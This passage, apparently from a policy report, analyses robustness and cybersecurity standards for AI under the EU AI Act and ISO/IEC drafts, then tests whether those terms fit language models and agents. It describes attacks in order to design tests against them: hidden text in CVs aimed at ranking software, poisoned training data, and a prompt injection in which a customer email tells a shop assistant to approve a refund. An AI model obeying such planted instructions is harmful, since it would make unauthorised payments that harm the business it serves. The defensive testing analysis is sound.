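Article 15 covers adversarial examples in paragraph 5, under cybersecurity, together with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". The ISO/IEC Part 3 draft places adversarial examples under robustness, so a test report written for one document has to be rearranged for the other.

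| What the tester examines | ISO/IEC Part 3 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power line noise in an ECG | In-domain robustness | Robustness, paragraph 4 |
| An ECG that somebody altered to fool the network | In-domain robustness | Cybersecurity, paragraph 5 |
| False records that somebody slipped into the training data | Not a change to an input | Cybersecurity, paragraph 5 |
| A network that learns from its own biased outputs | Tests on new and earlier data | Robustness, paragraph 4 |

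*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of failure, which is unintentional for robustness and intentional for cybersecurity.

A neural network can't distinguish an attack from an innocent mistake if both produce the same input. Suppose an applicant copies the job advertisement into her CV in white letters, which the recruiter doesn't notice but the ranking program reads. Another applicant uses a template that happens to contain the same invisible text. Only the first applicant is attacking the program, but the two files can be identical. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply here, because the employer invited both applicants to send a CV. The sensible reading is that the first applicant had permission to apply but not to manipulate the ranking.

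The distinction is still useful to the developer, who has to estimate the two causes differently. The developer can count how often a template added hidden text to past CVs, perhaps in 2 of every 1,000. That figure is of little use for predicting attacks, since many applicants may copy the trick once it spreads online.

Paragraph 5 also covers more than a steady output, since it mentions measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. Some attackers need thousands of tries to find a change to the input that works, and a provider can stop them by limiting how many requests each user may send. This limit protects the system without altering the network, so an attack test on the network alone would show no improvement.

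Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements that its certificate covers. The presumption does not extend to the robustness requirements. Such a certificate could count as evidence about deliberately altered ECGs but not about power line noise, even if the same laboratory tested both.

JTC 21 is preparing a separate draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282. The American institute NIST published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025 that covers many of the same topics. For systems that make predictions, NIST sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Adversarial examples belong to the first group, both kinds of poisoning to the second, and most confidentiality attacks to the third. The taxonomy has no counterpart to "model flaws", which is understandable because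 a flaw isn't an attack. An accidental flaw could equally count as a fault under paragraph 4.

NIST's taxonomy helps people name attacks, but it sets no requirements to conform to. If the Commission cites the finished version of prEN 18282, conformity with that standard will carry legal weight. A provider could use the taxonomy to check whether its tests have missed a kind of attack, then use the European standard to show compliance.

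### One standard for every sector, or several

JTC 21 works mainly on horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, rather than vertical standards, which cover a single sector or use. Tamponi and colleagues argue that horizontal standards alone leave too much for providers to interpret, because the answers to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" depend on the sector and use.

Two studies test networks that detect disease in medical images. The first uses six attack methods, each at three strengths, to measure the robustness of a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. The second tests a network that detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using American images after training on images from a hospital in Shenzhen. Both report the change in AUROC, which measures how well a network ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. Under the AI Act, the first study's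 results would be evidence of cybersecurity and the second's would be evidence of robustness.

The comparison shows only that two research teams chose different tests, not that the two uses need different tests. The kidney network was also trained on one collection of slides and applied to slides from another, in Aachen, so a change of source matters there too. A regulator could reasonably ask both developers for both kinds of evidence. But details such as which scanners to include and how many missed cases are tolerable do depend on the use.

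The Commission's guidance has been mixed. According to Tamponi and colleagues, its Joint Research Centre asks in a report for a small number of horizontal requirements that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. Under the standardisation request, which is more practical, a standard that cannot cover every purpose should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

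Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system instead. For the mammogram network, it could look like this:

- A horizontal standard defines robustness and the evidence that every provider must supply.
- A standard for medical imaging lists the perturbations that matter, such as low contrast, dense tissue and a new scanner model, with their causes and possible remedies.
- A repository, which the European standards bodies maintain, links each perturbation to recommended tests, measures and benchmarks. Providers can propose new methods and report their experience.
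- Regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise tests in realistic conditions, show whether the system holds up outside the laboratory.

One argument for horizontal standards is that a single text is more efficient to write and maintain than many, which Tamponi and colleagues accept. A company that sells the same text classifier to employers and universities would also have only one standard to follow. In addition, some high-risk uses, such as recruitment, have no equivalent of EASA to write detailed requirements.

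Time is another argument. Nearly three and a half years passed between the acceptance of the request and the first citation of a standard, which covered management procedures. Sector committees could work in parallel, but they would compete for the same experts, and providers of high-risk systems need usable standards by December 2027.

A horizontal standard could demand more than the current texts do, for instance by requiring every provider to complete the four-blank sentence. But choosing the tolerance for missed cancers takes knowledge of mammography, so sector-specific standards are hard to replace for that decision.

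The repository is the least convincing layer. Tamponi and colleagues want it because benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while standards take years to revise. But the presumption of conformity covers only the edition of a standard that the Commission has cited. Suppose that edition names an old, weak attack and the repository recommends a stronger one. A provider can keep the presumption by running only the old attack, so it has a reason to avoid the new one, which may reveal failures that it would then have to fix. Providers would also have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass. The standards bodies would need people to vet each proposal, and the Commission would need a quick way to cite the result.

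### Reading the rules, and seeing who writes them

A provider that wants the presumption from EN 18286 has to know what the standard requires. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the full text as a download "after purchase". People who don't build systems may also need the text, such as a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the employer's supplier should have checked.

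In a similar case, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission in 2018 for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and a lower court agreed. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned both decisions in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in access to them outweighed the reasons for refusing.

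The judgment concerns only requests for documents that the Commission holds. It doesn't oblige sellers of standards to stop charging, and it didn't abolish copyright in standards. Its reasoning depends on the legal effects of harmonised standards, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series doesn't have those effects. If a future European standard on robustness specified a method "as described in ISO/IEC 24029-3", a reader could obtain the European text from the Commission but might still have to buy the ISO/IEC one to understand it.

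A second dispute is about how the standards are made. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Commission that the meetings had no public minutes or list of participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for the standards bodies and is included in their code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of each meeting.

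In September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after a complainant asked the Commission for documents on the experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises her questions about the standards bodies' transparency rules and how the Commission monitors the process and will review its outcomes. In a letter of April 2026, Anjinho (2026) cited the 2024 judgment and asked to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent. Because the request concerns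 drafting, people might still have to pay to read a standard that met it in full.

The Commission's defence is weaker because the committees settle more than technical questions. A committee that lists the perturbations a mammogram network must withstand also influences which patients the standard protects. If the list left out biopsy clips, a network that fails on mammograms that show them could still conform to the standard, and patients would have good reason to ask whether the people who wrote the list worked for the companies that sell such networks.

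## Whether the terms fit language models and AI agents

Most examples in the ISO/IEC 24029 series concern networks that return a label, a quantity or a manoeuvre, whereas a large language model returns free text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. An AI agent built on such a model also takes actions, such as sending emails or making payments.

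An online shop's assistant that answers customers' questions about returns can serve as a test case. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after an online order.

### A domain without an edge

In Part 2, ISO/IEC treats English sentences as an unbounded domain, but a language model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so its inputs are finite. With 50,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are $50{,}000^{1{,}000}$ inputs, a number with about 4,700 digits. By Part 2's definition this domain is bounded, but the bound doesn't help a tester, because the limit on length excludes almost nothing that people want to write.

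A general-purpose assistant is meant to handle many kinds of text, such as recipes, contracts and Welsh poems. If its domain includes every text, the term "out-of-distribution robustness" applies to no input, and in-domain robustness again means robustness under "any circumstances".

The shop can set limits on its domain that the model's developer can't. The domain could be questions in English about returns, up to 200 words long, with at most two typing errors per sentence. ISO/IEC allows attributes that aren't numbers, such as the words in a sentence, so language and topic qualify if a person or program can recognise them. Customers will still ask questions outside the domain, such as ones about the weather. The shop has to specify another behaviour for those questions, such as politely declining, and measure how often the assistant does it.

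### Different answers to the same question

Stability compares the output for a changed input with the output for the original, which assumes that the original input has only one output. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a program usually draws one at random. The same question might therefore get an answer that starts with "Yes" one time and "Sure" the next.

Removing the random draw doesn't always make a model's answers repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a large model set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The server processes requests in groups whose size depends on how busy it is, and the group size changed the order in which the computer added numbers. The resulting rounding errors occasionally changed which of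 two nearly equally probable tokens the model chose. After he rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A tester therefore needs a baseline for how often repeated runs of the same question agree. Suppose they agree in meaning 90% of the time, while answers to the original question and a reworded version agree 85% of the time. The rewording accounts for about 5 points of disagreement, but a tester without the baseline would attribute all 15 to it.

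ISO/IEC's definition of robustness works better with randomness than its definition of stability does, because robustness is defined in terms of a level of performance, which can be an average over many runs.

### One question, ten wordings

Suppose a tester asks, "Can I return a coat I ordered online 20 days ago?" and then rewords the question in ten ways. Assistant A answers the original with "Yes, you have 30 days." Its ten further answers are:

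- the same sentence, twice
- the same information in other words, five times
- "Yes, you have 30 days, but the coat must be unworn," once
- "No, the limit is 14 days," twice

The tester counts an answer as correct if it gives the right decision and the right deadline. Assistant B has learned an old policy. It answers the original question and nine of the rewordings with "No, the limit is 14 days," and once makes the same claim in different words.

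| Score over ten rewordings | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 20% | 90% |
| Equivalent meaning | 70% | 100% |
| Correct | 80% | 0% |

The Part 3 draft defines stability using the phrase "invariant output", which literally means identical wording. By that criterion, six good answers from A count as failures. Equivalent meaning is a better criterion, but it still ranks B first and penalises A for mentioning a condition that the customer needs to know. Only the last row shows which assistant the shop should buy. The draft's test for a performance drop doesn't show this either, because B is wrong both before and after the rewording, so its performance doesn't drop.

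Somebody also has to decide when two answers are equivalent. One possible rule is that each answer must imply the other. "You have 30 days" doesn't imply that the coat must be unworn, so the two answers differ under this rule. Testers often leave the decision to a second language model, whose mistakes affect the result. If the second model wrongly classifies 5% of equivalent pairs as different, a perfectly stable assistant has a measured failure rate of 5% and fails a test with a limit of 2%. The tester should have people check a sample of the second model's decisions.

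Average accuracy also does not show how errors are distributed across questions. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, each worded ten ways, and gets 80% of the answers right. It may fail 20 questions in every wording, which suggests that it lacks the information, or it may fail every question in two of the ten wordings. The share of questions it answers correctly in all ten wordings is 80% in the first case and zero in the second.

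### Studies of reworded and misspelled inputs

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions in six common benchmarks and gave them to 34 language models. The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed relatively stable. A buyer could therefore rely on the original questions to choose between two models, but not to check that a model meets a minimum accuracy. Some models may have seen the original questions during training, which would have made their first scores too high, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models are fragile.

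*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tests how four models respond to altered messages from patients. The researchers added typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or dramatic language, left the clinical facts alone, and asked the models what the patient should do. The models advised managing the problem at home about 7 to 9 percent more often when the messages were altered. A doctor might learn something from an anxious tone, but not from an extra space. A failure rate that counts every changed answer equally wouldn't show that the changes tended to steer patients away from care.

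In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

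The researchers also ran each task repeatedly. The models' good runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad runs widened considerably. A test with one run per task would not have shown this difference.

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, and the newer ones may do better. The study designs will stay useful longer than the figures, and an organization can repeat them with its own questions.

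### Sensitivity and relevance

Sensitivity requires a distance between two outputs. Counting changed words works badly, because "You can return it" and "You can't return it" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A program can convert each answer into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, but nobody can say in advance what a distance of 0.2 means to a customer. For the shop, a better output is a value extracted from the text, such as the number of days allowed for a return. If that number changes from 30 to 14, the distance is 16 days, and the sensitivity formula applies as usual.

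Relevance is hard to check token by token. If the assistant reads 300 tokens and writes 150, each output token has its own ranking of at least 300 inputs, which gives at least 45,000 values for one answer. Treating whole documents as inputs makes the check manageable. If the tester removes the returns policy from the material and the assistant still answers "30 days", the answer didn't depend on that copy of the policy. The assistant may have memorised the figure, in which case it will keep repeating it after the shop changes the deadline.

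### Instructions inside the input

Suppose a customer's email includes an instruction for the assistant to approve a refund. The email is in English, concerns a return and is short enough, so it lies inside the domain. The assistant should read the instruction without obeying it, but should obey if the shop's manager put the same words in its standing instructions.

ISO/IEC's *Informationstechnik* (2025), the draft of Amendment 1 to the vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, defines a prompt as an input that provides "overarching instructions on how to process the input". The definition separates instructions from the material to process, but in the model both are tokens in one sequence. In the same draft, ISO/IEC describes how a system places retrieved text in the model's context window together with the prompts.

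Existing terms can express part of the requirement. A tester can add an instruction to 1,000 emails and count how often the refund decision changes, much as the Part 3 draft suggests adding random web addresses to posts. Only the decision has to stay the same, since a summary of the email may need to mention the added instruction.

The source of each passage can also be an attribute, because the software around the model tracks which text came from a customer. Part 2 has no concept for a rule about whose instructions the model should follow. The term "adversarial example" doesn't supply one. It also implies a slight change, whereas a planted instruction can be a page long and easy to see. NIST's taxonomy of attacks calls this indirect prompt injection, but that term doesn't define the correct behaviour either.

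A test should check whether an assistant follows planted instructions and whether it ignores legitimate ones. An assistant that ignores all instructions in documents will resist planted ones, but it will also fail a customer who asks for help following the instructions on a returns form.

### What formal methods have proved about transformers

Most language models are transformers, which use self-attention. ISO/IEC gives two reasons in Part 2 why self-attention is hard to verify. "Cross-position dependency" means that changing one word affects the internal numbers for all the others. "Cross-nonlinearity" means that the network multiplies together numbers that are known only as ranges. In the tank controller, by contrast, one of the two numbers in each product is a fixed weight, so a range for the input gives an exact range for the product.

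The method that ISO/IEC describes splits each transformer layer into simpler steps and encloses each step between linear bounds. For a product of two numbers $u$ and $v$ that both lie between 1 and 3, one pair of valid bounds is

$$u + v - 1 \;\le\; u v \;\le\; 3u + v - 3$$

At $u = v = 2$, the true product is 4, but the bounds allow anything from 3 to 5. A transformer contains a huge number of such products, and the gaps accumulate.

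The description matches a method by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They verified networks of up to three layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, allowing one or two words to change. Each changed word's vector, the list of numbers that represents it, could move within a small ball, which may not contain the vector of any other word. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) adapted zonotopes to transformers. They verified regions with an average radius 28 times larger than before, and also proved that some classifications stay the same when synonyms replace words.

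These results concern classifiers. The winning tool in the 2026 verification contest left many questions undecided even for vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times larger. Free text adds another difficulty. ISO/IEC notes that the network generates output one part at a time, taking earlier parts into account. Any uncertainty about the first word therefore carries over to the second.

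Besides size, another obstacle is that proving equivalent meaning would require a formula for meaning, which nobody has. If the program always picks the most probable token, a tool could in principle prove that the choice of token at each step would stay the same, but this would only prove identical wording, the least useful score in the coat example. A proof is more realistic if the shop makes the system choose from a fixed list of decisions, such as "accept", "refuse" and "ask a person", because the property to be proved then concerns a label.

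### Agents and reachability

Reachability, meaning whether a system can arrive at certain states, is the property closest to what an agent does. ISO/IEC uses "agent" for anything that senses its environment and acts on it, so the tank controller is an agent too. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC describes reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the network runs in a loop and the tested inputs form a coherent sequence.

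Suppose the shop has an agent that reads invoices, searches the order records, writes to suppliers and pays them. The failure states are those where money has gone to an account that isn't on the approved list. The shop must also define goal states, where genuine suppliers have been paid, because an agent that never paid anyone would never reach a failure state.

Testing single steps overstates how reliably an agent completes whole tasks. If the agent chooses correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake in $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%, of cases. Only complete runs can show the actual success rate, which could be higher because the agent may notice and correct a mistake, or lower if one misreading affects everything that follows.

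ISO/IEC warns in the draft that sampling can miss sequences that lead to the states in question, and that the probability of the missed sequences is hard to assess. It recommends sampling only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the sample includes enough sequences to cover the possibilities, but gives no figure for either condition. An agent that writes free text has too many output dimensions to meet the first condition. Even if a tester records only which of four actions the agent takes at each step, 20 steps allow $4^{20}$ sequences, about a trillion.

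Sampling can still support a limited claim. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a wrong payment, its failure rate is at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, for invoices like those in the test. A shop that processes 10,000 invoices a month could still make about 30 wrong payments each month. The estimate also does not cover fraudsters who study the agent and design an invoice to trick it.

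Modelling the environment is an even bigger problem. Engineers can describe an aircraft's movement with equations, but the payment agent's environment includes suppliers who can write anything. One solution is to limit what the agent can do. If the bank's software rejects every account that isn't on an approved list, and the agent can't edit the list, the failure state is unreachable whatever the model writes. Because the bank's software is ordinary code, engineers can verify it without analysing the network. The guarantee covers only the specified failure, so the agent could still pay an approved supplier twice.

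### Standards in preparation

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies existing software testing standards to AI systems and bases the choice of tests on risk. Part 7, registered as a project in April 2025, covers red teaming, in which people or models probe a system for weaknesses.

Part 8 covers systems that turn prompts into text. Singapore proposed it, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, and ISO/IEC says a working group has prepared a draft. In the proposal, ISO/IEC calls current assessment methods fragmented and intends to make results comparable. But the document will not directly set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could follow it with 50 prompts and another with 50,000. The proposal's long list of related standards leaves out the ISO/IEC 24029 series.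 If the final text also omits the series, testers of language models may develop a separate vocabulary for robustness.

ISO/IEC 23282 covers how to evaluate language processing by measuring the quality of a system's results, with numerical metrics and other methods (ISO/IEC, 2026). The draft is open for comments until 4 November 2026. The robustness series depends on it because the Part 3 draft refers to 23282 for the performance measures to use on language tasks. Until 23282 is final, a tester who wants to measure a performance drop in the shop's assistant has no settled list of measures to choose from.

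A companion report, ISO/IEC's *Overview of AI tasks and functionalities related to natural language processing*, identifies competing terms for the same tasks. Portail Qualité lists guidance on the risks of generative AI and on the quality of its output as under development in July 2026.

Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989 adds terms such as "prompt", "token" and "large language model", but does not change the definition of robustness. Voting on it ended in November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) has a European publication date of 17 March 2027. Two definitions in the draft need repair. It defines a foundation model as usable for many tasks "in one or more domains", where "domains" apparently means fields such as medicine, not sets of inputs. It also defines a token as a unit that the model treats as "semantically meaningful", although many tokens are fragments such as "ing".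 ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025 under a title that does not indicate its subject.

### Extending the vocabulary or adding to its foundations

On one view, the existing vocabulary only needs new attributes and measures. In Part 2, ISO/IEC states that its list of properties isn't exhaustive, and the Part 3 draft already contains tests for text. The shop can also complete the four-blank sentence: "The assistant answers 92% of questions about returns correctly in their original wording, and this share falls by no more than 3 percentage points when customers reword the questions and make up to two typing errors per sentence." A developer can test this claim without any new concept.

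The opposing position is that free text breaks the assumptions behind the concepts. A supplier can't state a domain for a model that accepts any input. "The same output" has no meaning until someone defines when two outputs count as equivalent and fixes the number of runs. An agent may cause harm through an action that follows from twenty acceptable sentences. In the Part 8 proposal, ISO/IEC partly supports this view by arguing that assessment has to differ because the output is "less bounded and predictable".

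The first position is stronger on the definition of robustness, which still applies once the parties choose an application and a measure of correctness. It is also right about reachability, because the concept fits agents well even though the evidence is difficult to get. Stability needs more than a new attribute, because a criterion for free text has to include a rule for when two outputs are equivalent and a baseline for how much outputs vary across repeated runs.

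The strongest argument for the second position concerns instructions. In the older examples, the input is evidence about the world, which the network interprets correctly or incorrectly. A language model's input also includes commands, and whether the model should follow one depends on who gave it. A standard could add authority as a basic concept and require documentation of which sources may instruct the system and what each may ask for. The shop's entry might allow the manager to change the refund policy but allow customers to choose only the language of the reply. A tester could then judge whether the system should have obeyed an instruction without having to guess what the shop intended.
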